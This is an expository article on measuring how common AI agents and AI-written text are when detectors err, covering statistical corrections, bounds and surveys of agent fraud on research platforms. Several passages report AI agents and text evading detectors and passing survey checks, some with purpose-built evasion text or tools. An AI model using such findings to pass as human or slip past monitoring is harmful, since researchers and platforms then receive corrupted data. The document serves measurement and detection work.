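If sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and specificity stays at 0.97, J falls from 0.87 to 0.57. If the correction still uses the old J, every corrected share is 66% of the true one, which can hide real growth.

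| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| True share of agents | 2% | 3% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Flagged share | 4.74% | 4.71% |
| Share corrected with the old error rates | 2.00% | 1.97% |

The study would report no growth, although the number of agents had risen by half. The second wave's flagged share would also fit a true share of 5.7% and a sensitivity of 0.33, so researchers couldn't detect the problem from the flags alone.

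The error is larger for interactions because the detector has to recognize the agents at both ends. The matrix correction divides by J², so an outdated sensitivity makes the corrected AI-to-AI share (J′/J)² times the true share. In this example, the corrected share is 43% of the true share.

### An outdated specificity

If sensitivity is unchanged but the false-positive rate has risen by d, the old correction gives

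π̂ = π + (1 − π)·d/J

When agents are rare, a rise in the false-positive rate from 3% to 4% adds about 1.1 percentage points to the corrected share. A platform with 1% agents then appears to have 2.1%, and one with none appears to have 1.1%.

For the earlier platform, where agents make up 5% of endpoints and 1% of interactions are AI-to-AI, the following table shows the estimates that the old error rates would give after each change.

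| Change since the detector's test | Agents' share of endpoints | AI-to-AI share | AI-to-AI share ÷ share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 1.00% | 4.0 |
| Sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60 | 3.3% | 0.43% | 4.0 |
| False-positive rate rises from 3% to 4% | 6.1% | 1.10% | 3.0 |
| Both | 4.4% | 0.50% | 2.6 |

As in the earlier calculations, lower sensitivity alone does not change the ratio of AI-to-AI interactions to the number expected by chance, but more false positives make agents seem less likely to seek each other out.

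Human behavior can change enough to cause such errors even without AI. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) trained the word-frequency method of Liang and colleagues on scientific abstracts from 2010, then applied it to later human-written ones. The method attributed 2.3% of sentences from 2010 to AI, and 15.1% of those from 2020, when almost nobody used language models to write abstracts. Correcting the 2020 figure with the 2010 error rate would still leave an AI share of about 13%.

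Ten years is a long gap, and a method based on word frequencies may be unusually sensitive to changes in vocabulary. But human writing may now change faster than abstracts did between 2010 and 2020, as people who read a lot of AI text adopt its habits. Such change is hard to measure because, as Ren and colleagues point out, text that is known to be human mostly dates from before 2022. Researchers can pay people to write new text under supervision, but that text may differ from what people write on their own.

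### A changing mix of agents

A detector's sensitivity is an average over types of agent. If type k makes up a fraction wₖ of the agents and the detector catches a fraction Seₖ of that type, then

Se = Σ wₖ·Seₖ

Suppose a detector catches 95% of product A and 45% of product B. If 10% of agents are product B, the overall sensitivity is 0.90. If product B's share grows to 70%, the sensitivity falls to 0.60, even though the detector and both products are unchanged.

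The mix of material can also change in ways that make detection easier. Among the web pages that Visokay and colleagues studied, the share with at least 300 words rose from 49% in 2019 to 54% in 2026. Detectors do worse on short texts, so this change alone would make them catch a larger fraction of AI text.

If the detector flags a new type of agent only as often as it flags people, the correction counts those agents as people. A corrected share of 2% then means agents of the detectable types make up 2% of accounts, and the total could be anything above that. If the detector flags the new agents less often than people, perhaps because the agents make fewer typing errors, the corrected share is even lower. In both cases the estimate is a lower bound, as long as the false-positive rate hasn't risen.

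### Two tests of text detectors

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages, including news, reviews, novels and résumés, and on matching passages from each of four AI models. Pangram, one of the detectors, flagged at most 1% of human passages in any genre and missed at most 2% of AI passages for any combination of genre and model.

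For these results, Jabarian and Imas chose the cutoff for each genre that maximized J on the same passages. With a single cutoff of 0.5, Pangram still flagged no human passages and missed 1% to 3% of AI text, depending on the model. But another detector, Originality.ai, missed 3% to 37%, compared with at most 5% at the tuned cutoffs. A study without labels of its own could not tune cutoffs this way. Jabarian and Imas did not expect their results to last and recommended routine audits.

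In 2026, the research institute Epoch AI tested newer versions of three detectors on 495 human passages written before 2022 and on text from three recent models. Each model wrote some passages from a plain prompt and others in the style of a particular author.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages missed, plain prompt | 0% | 1% | 0% |
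| AI passages missed, imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| – fiction only | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| – scientific writing only | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Pangram's sensitivity was 100%, 90% or 75%, depending on which AI passages are counted. It missed 16 of the 33 passages in which Google's Gemini model imitated scientific writing. If a researcher measured sensitivity on plainly prompted text, but all the AI text in the field consisted of such imitations, the corrected share of AI text would be about half the true share.

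Pangram caught every plainly prompted passage from the newer models, so the two tests don't show that it got worse between 2025 and 2026. *LLMTrace* (2025) also found no sign that newer models were harder to detect. One of its detectors did better on newer models, probably because their text was closer to its training data than the text of some older, smaller models was. Detection seems to depend on whether the detector's training covered a given kind of text, not on how recent the model is.

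### New models

A new model can still cause a sharp drop in the detection rate until the vendor retrains the detector. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. When Ren and colleagues had it rewrite scientific abstracts, Pangram labeled only 34% of the results as AI-written or AI-assisted, although Pangram had been nearly perfect on older models. Detection improved greatly after Pangram released a new version in May.

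Pangram measured 99.5% sensitivity to GPT-5.4 in its own test. Ren and colleagues could not explain the difference but suggested that the length of the texts or their choice of prompt and data may have contributed. If their figure is right for abstracts, a study that assumed near-perfect sensitivity would have counted only about a third of the abstracts GPT-5.4 wrote. After the update, the count could have nearly tripled without any change in the abstracts.

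The decline can also be gradual. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested detectors on 10,866 AI-generated images that users of the social network X had identified in public notes, and on as many real images. A detector called RINE caught 74.7% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39.3% of those from late 2025. For another, BFree, the share fell from 70.7% to 41.7%. False-positive rates stayed within a narrow range.

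Even a small change in the false-positive rate matters for a detector this weak. If each period had equal numbers of real and AI images, RINE's published accuracy implies that its false-positive rate rose from about 26% to 31% and its J fell from 0.48 to 0.08. Correcting a late-2025 count with early-2023 error rates would then give an AI share between 10% and 27%, whatever the true share was. The detectors probably miss an even larger share of the AI images that no user noticed.

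### Evasion

Ren and colleagues also produced text designed to evade Pangram, and its detection rate fell from 96% to 27%. If every agent on a platform were equally evasive and there were no false positives, a correction based on the 96% rate would give estimates equal to 28% of the true share of agents and 8% of the true share of AI-to-AI interactions. These are worst cases, because most operators probably don't try to evade detection. The size of the error depends on how many do, which can't be determined from the flags.

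Retraining a detector helps only temporarily. Ren and colleagues repeatedly trained a detector on all the evasive text produced so far, then tested it on new text designed to evade the retrained version. In the third and final round, the detector caught 49% of the new text.

Detectors also differ in how well they resist evasion. When Jabarian and Imas used a commercial tool sold for evading detection, Pangram still detected nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres.

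Agents can also defeat checks without trying to evade detection, by becoming more capable. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, built a survey with attention checks, which are questions meant to catch respondents who aren't reading, and had agents fill it in. The agents used three AI models small enough to run on a single computer, and they passed the checks in every completed run.

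Researchers who used these checks as a detector would get a negative J. For example, if 5% of people fail a check and no agents do, sensitivity is 0, specificity is 0.95 and J is −0.05, so the flagged share falls as agents become more common.

After Panda and colleagues redesigned the survey page, the same agents did little better than chance on its image checks. But of three agents that could also see the page, one still passed most of the checks and the other two never completed the survey. The redesign raised sensitivity for one kind of agent, and researchers who tested it only on that kind would overestimate its benefit.

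### New labels in each wave

The most reliable remedy is to check a random subsample by hand in every wave, because this measures the errors the detector makes at that time. Suppose the platform in the first example has 10,000 accounts, and the researcher checks 1,000 in each wave, including about a third that the detector flagged. The estimated change from 2% to 3% would have a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points, just small enough to distinguish the change from zero.

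Most of this uncertainty comes from the second wave, in which the detector misses 120 agents instead of 20. As a detector gets worse, estimates from hand checks become less precise but remain unbiased if the reviewers are right. But reviewers who rely on the same evidence as the detector may be fooled by the same agents.

Running known agents through the detector in every wave is a cheaper way to notice a drop in sensitivity. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 should flag about 45 of 50 test agents, while one with a sensitivity of 0.60 should flag about 30, far too large a difference to be due to chance. The researcher should include agents released since the last wave and estimate sensitivity separately for each product. If the researcher knows the rough mix of products in use, weighting the sensitivities by that mix gives an updated average.

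The test agents also need varied tasks. *FP-Agent* (2026) trained a classifier to recognize seven web-browsing agents by their behavior. Its F1 score fell by as much as 0.369 on a task left out of its training.

Each wave also needs new verified humans to measure false positives.

### Rescoring stored data

If a vendor updates its detector between two waves, the researcher can't tell how much of the change in flags comes from the update. Epoch AI points out that vendors can make such updates without notice. Researchers can avoid this problem by storing the original posts, page visits or survey responses, not just the labels, and running every wave through the same version. Visokay and colleagues did this with web pages from 2019 to 2026.

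Scoring every wave with the same version of the detector removes the effect of detector updates but not of new agents. An old version may miss recent agents, while a newer one may have been trained on them. It therefore makes sense to rescore all the waves whenever a better version appears, and to measure its error rates on both old and new reference cases. If the vendor has withdrawn the old version, the researcher can still compare its stored labels with the new ones to see how much the update changed the results for each wave.

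Rescoring requires data that some studies can't keep. A website may delete its connection records after a few weeks, and a platform may forbid researchers from storing posts that users have deleted. A detector that relies on how a visitor moves through a page can't be rerun if the study saved only the page's address.

### Letting error rates vary over time

A statistical model can treat a detector's error rates as unknown and changing over time. Visokay and colleagues let each detector's sensitivity and specificity shift once after 2021, with a prior that made small shifts more likely than large ones. They acknowledge that the data can't separate a later change in sensitivity from a change in prevalence, so the result depends on the prior.

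Their prior for the shift in sensitivity has a standard deviation of 0.25 on the log-odds scale. Under this prior, a detector that starts with a sensitivity of 72.5%, close to the measured value for Pangram's open model on English text, will probably stay between about 62% and 81%. A fall from 90% to 60% would be more than seven standard deviations, which makes it practically impossible under the model. Such a narrow prior may be reasonable for the whole web, where text from older models stays online for years, but it would be too restrictive for a study of agents if one product could replace another within months.

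The researchers also tried a version in which prevalence could not change, so only the shift in error rates could explain the rise in flags. In this version, an estimated 5.2% of pages contained AI text in August 2026, compared with 24% in the main model. But it fitted the data far worse, and it could explain the rise on pages with English text only if the main detector was worse than chance. The data could rule out this explanation partly because the error rates could change only once, while flags kept rising for years. Error rates that kept changing could match that rise more closely.

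Ren and colleagues propose retraining the detector on each new batch of unlabeled field data. Their method starts from known human text and searches the batch for a group of texts that differs from it. It detected 93% of the text designed to evade Pangram, but it works only if the human text in the batch still resembles the known human text. To handle changes in human writing, they start from known AI text instead, which requires that AI text hasn't changed. Neither version works when human and AI text change at once, and each needs enough similar AI texts in the batch to form a recognizable group.

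### Leaving out one type of agent

Researchers can estimate how badly a detector would do on a new kind of agent by leaving one known kind out of its training and then testing on it. In *LOBO*, Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) introduced this test for Twitter bots, which were mostly scripted at the time. They trained a classifier on people and 500 bots of each type, then repeated the training with each type left out in turn.

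The classifier caught 94% of bots on average when its training included their type. When it didn't, the average fell to 58%, and for three types the rate was below 3%. If we ignore false positives, a correction based on the 94% rate would count about three-fifths of the bots of an average new type and almost none of the worst three.

Echeverría and colleagues then added a few examples of the missing type to the training data. The table shows what percentage of the remaining bots of that type the classifier caught.

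| Type of bot | No examples | 16 examples | 32 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts retweeting an Italian politician | 1% | 87% | 95% | 98% |
| Accounts spamming job offers | 4% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Accounts posting links to scam sites | 2% | 26% | 49% | 82% |
| Bots caught with honeypot accounts | 80% | 80% | 81% | 84% |

For some types, a few dozen labeled accounts were enough to restore detection, so finding the first examples of a new agent quickly can be very valuable. For other types, detection improved slowly or hardly at all. The honeypot bots remained hard to distinguish from ordinary users even with more labeled examples.

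For AI agents, leaving out a single product may make the test too easy, because another product in the training data may use the same model or browser software. It is safer to leave out every product that shares a model, then repeat the test for shared browser software. The result may still be optimistic, because the test includes only types that somebody has already identified.

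## What can be reported when the error rates are uncertain?

A researcher who can't label new accounts in every wave may have only a rough idea of the detector's current error rates. The flags don't supply the missing information. As *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* explains, researchers have to choose values for such error rates in advance, usually from outside evidence. Instead of choosing one value, they can do a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the estimate under a range of plausible assumptions. (The name has nothing to do with a detector's sensitivity.)

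### A lower bound from false positives

Suppose a test on verified humans puts the false-positive rate (FPR) at 3%, but nobody knows how many agents the detector misses. For a given number of flags, more missed agents mean a higher true share, so the lowest possible share comes from assuming that it misses none. With a sensitivity of 1, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives

π ≥ (q − FPR) / (1 − FPR)

On the 10,000-account platform, where the detector flags 3.87% of accounts, this is 0.0087/0.97, or 0.9%. Visokay and colleagues describe a study of conference peer reviews in which Russo and colleagues simply subtracted the false-positive rate from the flagged share. Here that would give 0.87%, which is slightly too cautious because it subtracts false positives for all 10,000 accounts, including the agents.

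The lower bound doesn't require testing the detector on agents, so it stays valid even if a new product evades the detector. There is no matching upper bound, because if the detector caught only 3.87% of agents, every account on the platform could be an agent. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) describes the same problem with missed infections and untested people, where it was easy to get a credible lower bound but hard to get an upper bound that was both credible and informative.

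If the false-positive rate is underestimated, the lower bound can exceed the true share. Overestimating the rate leaves the bound valid but lower than necessary. If the 3% false-positive rate came from 30 flags among 1,000 verified humans, its exact 95% interval extends to about 4.3%. This is more than the flagged share, so a lower bound that allows for this uncertainty is zero.

### Bounds from ranges of error rates

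To get an upper bound, the researcher has to set a limit on how many agents the detector could miss. Suppose tests on several products suggest a sensitivity between 0.60 and 0.95, and tests on several groups of people suggest a specificity between 0.96 and 0.98. The table shows the corrected share at the extremes of these ranges.

| | Specificity 0.96 | Specificity 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.60 | −0.2% | 3.2% |
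| Sensitivity 0.95 | −0.1% | 2.0% |

A share can't be negative, so the bounds are 0% and 3.2%. Because agents are rare here, most of this range again comes from uncertainty about the specificity.

Checking the four corners is enough because the corrected share moves in only one direction as either error rate changes while the other is held fixed. Raising the specificity always raises the corrected share. Raising the sensitivity lowers it if the flagged share is above the false-positive rate and raises it otherwise. So for any combination inside the ranges, one corner gives a result at least as high and another gives one at least as low. This requires the sensitivity to be above both the flagged share and the false-positive rate throughout the ranges.

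Economists call this approach partial identification, and Charles Manski has developed it since the late 1980s. The researcher starts with weak assumptions that most people would accept, finds every value of the unknown quantity that fits those assumptions and the data, and then shows how stronger assumptions narrow the set. The 2.7% to 90% range for autonomous accounts on Moltbook is one such bound. A larger sample would not narrow the 0% to 3.2% range, because that range reflects uncertainty about the detector. With only 10,000 accounts, the usual allowance for sampling error would raise the upper end to about 3.9%.

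The four corners can overstate the range when the two error rates are linked. Suppose a platform confirms that 100 of 1,000 test accounts are agents but won't say which, and the detector flags 117 of the 1,000. If the specificity is 0.98, the detector has flagged 18 humans and therefore 99 agents. If the specificity is 0.96, it has flagged 36 humans and 81 agents. Sensitivity could therefore range from 0.81 to 0.99, but a sensitivity of 0.81 can't occur with a specificity of 0.98. Ignoring the link raises the upper bound for the example platform from 1.9% to 2.4%. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) proves a similar result for medical tests checked against an imperfect reference test.

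The results also depend on which quantities the researcher bounds. Manski and Molinari assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative COVID-19 tests were correct. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objects that this assumption already restricts prevalence substantially. Even if no test came back positive, it would imply that 10% to 40% of tested people were infected. If 10% of tests were positive, it would imply a sensitivity between 22% and 53%, far below any plausible value. Stoye instead assumes that sensitivity is between 70% and 95%.

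A study of agents could make the same mistake by assuming that a seemingly modest 1% to 5% of unflagged accounts are agents. On the example platform, that would mean 96 to 481 missed agents. Since the detector caught 90, its sensitivity would be between 16% and 48%.

### Tipping points

A researcher can also calculate the error rate that would overturn a given conclusion. On the example platform, the corrected share falls to zero when the false-positive rate equals the flagged share, which happens at a specificity of 0.9613 regardless of the sensitivity.

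| Conclusion | Assumed | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The platform has some agents | – | Specificity is 0.9613 or lower |
| At least 0.5% of accounts are agents | Sensitivity 0.90 | Specificity is below 0.9656 |
| At most 2% of accounts are agents | Specificity 0.97 | Sensitivity is below 0.465 |

With a specificity of 0.9613, the detector would wrongly flag about 39 of every 1,000 humans instead of 30. Chance or a slightly different mix of people could produce a change of that size, so the evidence that the platform has any agents is weak. If the specificity is right, the claim that agents make up at most 2% is better supported, because it holds unless the detector misses more than half of the agents.

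Lash, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis*, call this method "target adjustment" and raise several objections. The method shows whether an error could explain away a result but doesn't give a plausible range for the true value. It is hard to interpret when several things could be wrong at once. It can also influence later judgments, since a researcher who has learned that the conclusion fails at a specificity of 0.9613 may be tempted to decide that this value is implausible. Writing down the plausible range for specificity before calculating the tipping point reduces this temptation.

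### Probabilistic bias analysis

The bounds treat every error rate in a range alike. If the researcher thinks some are more likely than others, probabilistic bias analysis can use that information:

1. Choose probability distributions for sensitivity and specificity.
2. Draw a value for each at random.
3. Calculate the corrected share with those values.
4. Discard the draw if the result is impossible, such as a negative share.
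5. Repeat thousands of times, then report the median and the middle 95% of the remaining results.

A full analysis also draws the flagged share from its sampling distribution. The table omits this step, so it shows only the effect of the assumed error rates. A uniform distribution makes every value in the range equally likely, while a triangular one rises steadily to a peak and then falls.

| Assumed specificity | Assumed sensitivity | Draws discarded | Median share | Middle 95% |
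|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0.96 to 0.98 | Uniform, 0.60 to 0.95 | 6.5% | 1.3% | 0.06% to 2.7% |
| Triangular, 0.96 to 0.98, peak 0.97 | Triangular, 0.60 to 0.95, peak 0.90 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.2% to 2.2% |
| Uniform, 0.94 to 0.97 | Uniform, 0.60 to 0.95 | 71% | 0.6% | 0.03% to 1.3% |

*Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* calls the method "semi-Bayesian". It uses prior distributions for the error rates but has no formal model for updating them with the data. If the data contain little information about the error rates, the results are nearly the same as those of a full Bayesian analysis.

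### Discarded draws

The last row of the table has the narrowest interval but the worst assumptions. If the specificity were between 0.94 and 0.97, the detector would usually produce more than 387 false positives from people alone. The interval is narrow because the analysis discards the 71% of draws that conflict with the observed flags, and the remaining 29% give similar answers. A reader who saw only "0.6%, with an interval from 0.03% to 1.3%" would think the study unusually precise.

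Lash and colleagues say that discarding a small proportion of draws may do little harm, but that researchers should report how many they discarded. A large proportion can mean that the assumed error rates are wrong or that the data have an unrecognized problem. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that reads head scans, for example, used 50,000 draws to allow for mistakes in the radiologists' reference labels and reported the proportion it kept as evidence of whether its assumptions fit the data.

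Even with a well-chosen distribution, the results can be misleading when agents are rare. On a platform with no agents, the example detector would flag about 3% of accounts, and half the draws under the first row's assumptions would give a negative share. Discarding those draws would leave a median of 0.7% and an interval that excludes zero. The interval therefore can't be used to test whether a platform has any agents. The tipping point or the percentage of negative draws is more informative for that purpose.

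### Where the distributions come from

Distributions based on judgment can be too narrow, because their width isn't tied to the number of accounts the researcher tested, as it is when they come from tests of the detector. The beta distribution, a common choice, makes it easy to see how much evidence is implied. In the head-scan study, the distribution for the radiologists' sensitivity was Beta(92, 8), roughly what 92 correct results in 100 known cases would justify. A researcher who assigns Beta(970, 30) to a detector's specificity without testing it is claiming about as much knowledge as a test on 1,000 verified humans would provide.

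Lash and colleagues warn that experts are often overconfident and may misjudge the quality of the literature, so they advise reading the studies directly instead of relying only on expert opinion. They also call uniform distributions "exceptionally unrealistic". A uniform distribution from 0.60 to 0.95 treats a sensitivity of 0.601 as no less likely than any other value in that range, but treats 0.599 as impossible. Lash and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with different distributions, especially wider ones.

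In Visokay and colleagues' web study, the estimated AI share of pages with no English depended on the prior for the shift in the detector's sensitivity. The estimate fell from 18.4% to 14.8% and then 13.3% as they increased the prior's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.25 and then 0.5. The estimate for English-only pages stayed at about 33%.

### Comparisons between groups

Suppose a second platform has a flagged share of 4.74%, compared with 3.87% on the first. The following table uses the same ranges as before, 0.60 to 0.95 for sensitivity and 0.96 to 0.98 for specificity.

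| Assumption | Second platform's share minus the first's |
|---|---|
| The error rates are the same on both platforms | 0.9 to 1.6 points |
| Each platform can have any error rates in the ranges | −2.4 to 4.7 points |

If the error rates are the same on both platforms, the second platform certainly has more agents, even though both platforms' shares are very uncertain. If the error rates can differ freely, we can't tell which platform has more. A useful summary is the tipping point, the smallest difference in error rates that would explain the whole gap. If the first platform has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, the tipping point is a false-positive rate just 0.9 percentage points higher on the second. Differences of that size are realistic, since Visokay and colleagues found a three-point difference between .edu and .com pages.

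A probabilistic analysis that draws the two platforms' error rates independently treats a high false-positive rate on one as no evidence of a high rate on the other. With sensitivity fixed at 0.90 and specificity drawn uniformly and separately for each platform, the second platform has more agents in only 84% of draws, compared with all of them when both platforms share one draw of specificity. Both extremes are usually wrong when the same detector scores both platforms. Lash and colleagues recommend a high positive correlation in that case, and warn that leaving it out can give results more misleading than the uncorrected interval. A detector's sensitivity and specificity can also be related. If the uncertainty is about where a vendor has set the cutoff, higher sensitivity goes with lower specificity.

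Reporting more than one scenario helps because the right correlation may be unknown. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* reports three analyses of possible errors in how people reported their diet. One assumes the same error rates in every group, and the other two let the rates differ.

Even when the error rates are equal in both groups, an uncorrected comparison understates the difference between them. This is cautious if the researcher wants to show that the groups differ, but not if the aim is to show that they are similar. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that propose new drugs. In a study of agents, if Youden's J were 0.57, a true gap of 1.5 points would appear as less than 0.9, and the study could wrongly conclude that the gap was under one point.

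Some differences keep the same direction even when their size is uncertain. In every version of Visokay and colleagues' model that let both prevalence and error rates change, the AI share was 14.6 to 19.9 percentage points higher for English-only pages than for pages with no English.

### Bounds or priors?

Manski and Molinari consider it "misguided" to report a single estimate that depends on poorly justified assumptions. They also criticize ordinary sensitivity analysis, because trying several strong assumptions doesn't help if none of them is realistic. By this argument, a researcher who knows only that specificity is between 0.96 and 0.98 should report an interval of 0% to 3.2%. The narrower intervals from probabilistic analysis come from the assumed shapes of the distributions, not from anything the researcher has observed.

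Wide bounds can still settle a question. Manski and Molinari could say only that between 0.3% and 51% of Italy's population had been infected by 6 April 2020, but that was enough to show that at most 8.6% of infected people had died, well below the 12.5% among confirmed cases. Under Stoye's assumptions about sensitivity, and the assumption that infected people were at least as likely to be tested as others, the lower bound on the death rate was well above the rate for influenza by mid-April.

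Those who prefer priors reply that bounds present the most extreme combinations as prominently as the most plausible ones. Lash and colleagues note that tables of fixed scenarios can draw attention to implausible values and don't summarize the overall uncertainty. They also object to any distribution with hard limits, since researchers are seldom certain that the true value lies inside them. The same objection applies to bounds, because the 3.2% is an upper limit only if the detector catches at least 60% of agents. A researcher who rejects priors but corrects with one fixed error rate is still using a very strong prior. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026) describes this common practice as a prior with all its weight on a single point.

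For counts of AI agents, it seems better to put a prior on the detector's specificity and only bounds on its sensitivity. Researchers can test a detector on many kinds of people and use the variation in its false-positive rate to build a distribution for specificity. They have no comparable evidence about agents that nobody has identified, so a precise distribution for sensitivity would mostly be a guess. A study could therefore draw specificity from a distribution and report the result separately for several values of sensitivity. If someone has to use the count to decide something, such as whether to discard a survey, the study may have to use distributions for both, but readers should be able to replace them with their own.

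### What to publish

Many studies don't give readers enough information to do this. Visokay and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, or groups of studies, that estimated the prevalence of AI text. At least five didn't correct for text that the detector missed, and three reported no measure of uncertainty.

A study that reports "3.9% agents, using a detector with 97% accuracy" can't be corrected, because accuracy combines sensitivity and specificity in proportions that depend on the test set. A few counts are far more useful: 387 of 10,000 accounts flagged, 180 of 200 known agents flagged and 30 of 1,000 known humans flagged. With them, a reader can recalculate the corrected share, its confidence interval, the lower bound and the tipping point. A study should publish:

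- the unit counted, the definition of an agent, the treatment of hybrid accounts and how the researcher sampled the accounts
- the detector's name, version and cutoff, and the date it ran
- the number of accounts and flags in each group and wave, preferably at several cutoffs
- the detector's results on known agents and known humans as counts, separately for each agent product and each group of people
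- the source of each reference label, the number of undecided cases and, for a hand-checked subsample, each account's probability of selection
- for interactions, the number with each pair of labels, since totals for single accounts don't show who interacted with whom
- the assumed ranges or distributions, the reasons for them, any correlations between them and the share of draws discarded
- the code, with one correction worked through by hand

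Lash and colleagues add that researchers should report every sensitivity analysis they ran, not just the interesting ones, and put the full results online if a journal has no room for them. Privacy rules may prevent researchers from releasing posts or account names, but a table of scores and reference labels with the names removed is often enough to redo the correction.

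## Why do studies of AI agents in online surveys disagree?

Researchers recruit many survey respondents from online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which pay people a small amount for each survey. An AI agent could answer the surveys and collect the payments. Two studies from 2026 tried to measure how often this happens, and their results differ widely.

The lower figures come from *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. The study flagged 11% to 16% of MTurk respondents as agents, but at most 1% of those on any other platform. Prolific funded the study and supplied its main detector.

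The higher figures come from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026). They gave a survey containing 12 tests for AI to 893 respondents on seven platforms, 211 people in person and several AI agents. They kept the five tests failed by more than 40% of commercial agents given simple prompts but by fewer than 2% of the people tested in person. Depending on the platform, 6% to 41% of respondents failed at least one of these five tests, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person.

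### Correcting both studies

In a trial that Prolific ran itself, its check caught all 125 runs by five AI agents. According to Retraction Watch, it flagged none of 124 people. A check with a false-positive rate of 2.4% would still flag none of 124 people about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would do so 29% of the time. A survey in which 1% of respondents are flagged could therefore contain no agents. On MTurk, correcting for a false-positive rate of 2.4% would lower the estimated share of agents only from 11–16% to 9–14%.

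Haycraft Mee (2026) reports in *Introducing authenticity checks* that Prolific's check has flagged only 0.04% of more than a million submissions on its own platform. Even if all those flags were wrong, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.04%. If the rate is as low on other platforms, most of the flags there were probably correct. But people on those platforms may use devices or software that trigger false flags more often.

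The following table applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to Zhang and colleagues' results, assuming that the five tests miss no agents.

| Platform | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests | Corrected share if 2.4% of people fail | Corrected share if 6% of people fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6.4% | 2.8% |
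| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% | 8.6% | 5.1% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% | 9.6% | 6.2% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 8.8% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 17.6% | 14.5% |
| MTurk | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% | 39.5% | 37.2% |

The 2.4% correction is right only if people who take the survey online fail as rarely as the people tested in person. The last column is based on the assumption that Prolific has almost no agents, as Prolific's own check suggests, so its 6% failure rate is the rate for people online.

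Because the samples are small, Prolific's corrected share of 3.7% has a wide 95% interval, from about −0.2% to 7.6%. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between Prolific and the people tested in person. Yet in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary in the same journal, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) take the flagged share as the share of agents and treat its range of 6% to 41% as confirming "significant penetration" by AI bots on all major platforms.

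Sampling error can't explain the difference on MTurk, where the interval around 41% runs from 31% to 51%.

### What the tests measure

Prolific checks for automation. Verasight, a survey company whose respondents took part in both studies, says it monitors several things, including automated scripts, AI browser tools, navigation patterns and session data.

Zhang and colleagues use five tests, mainly of how respondents answer. One flags typing that is unusually fast or uniform, too few keystrokes, and some patterns of pasting. Another is a "reverse shibboleth", a question that an AI can answer but most people can't. Two more hide instructions in transparent text, which an AI reads but a person doesn't see. The last is reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visit looks.

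Someone who copies questions into a chatbot and pastes back the answers could fail the first four of these tests. Prolific's check for agents should not flag them, because they are using an ordinary browser, but Prolific has a separate check for AI-written answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that online respondents who looked up answers or pasted text could have failed their tests.

This could explain most of the difference on MTurk. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people. The share who gave AI-assisted responses ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on MTurk, but the study found no agents operating a browser. Suppose 16% of Zhang and colleagues' MTurk respondents were automated and all of them failed the typing test. The total would reach the observed 37% if only a quarter of the remaining respondents were people who failed the test by pasting.

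Zhang and colleagues also found that respondents who failed the tests rated using AI in surveys as much more ethical than other respondents did. They present this as evidence that AI responses can change a survey's results, but people who use chatbots to answer surveys would probably give the same ratings themselves.

### AI help in 1% of submissions

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues observed this kind of chatbot use directly in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (October 2026). They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with the times of their 712,930 submissions. They then used an AI classifier to identify submissions in which ChatGPT had contributed to an answer, and found 7,100, or 1.0%.

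Workers sent ChatGPT any message during only 1.8% of submissions, so the classifier can't have missed much more ChatGPT use in these histories. The histories leave out other chatbots, which three-quarters of the workers used more than once a month. But all 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, so they may use AI more than Prolific's workers in general.

The result depends heavily on whether a study counts submissions or workers. ChatGPT was involved in 1% of submissions, but 68% of workers had used it on at least one. 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and leaving them out lowers the rate per submission to 0.4%. Rates could therefore differ considerably between platforms because some are better at removing a few heavy users.

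Other studies have looked for different signs of trouble on Prolific. *Mission Possible*, by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues, compared people with 240 runs by AI agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that 98% of Prolific respondents passed its video question, compared with 17% of the agent runs. If agents on Prolific failed as often as the tested ones, they could make up at most 2.4% of respondents, and that would require every failure to have come from an agent. *A Crisis of Unverifiable Data* looked for signs of fraud in respondents' IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections.

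| What the researchers looked for on Prolific | Share | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of automation (Prolific's check) | 0.04% | Submissions |
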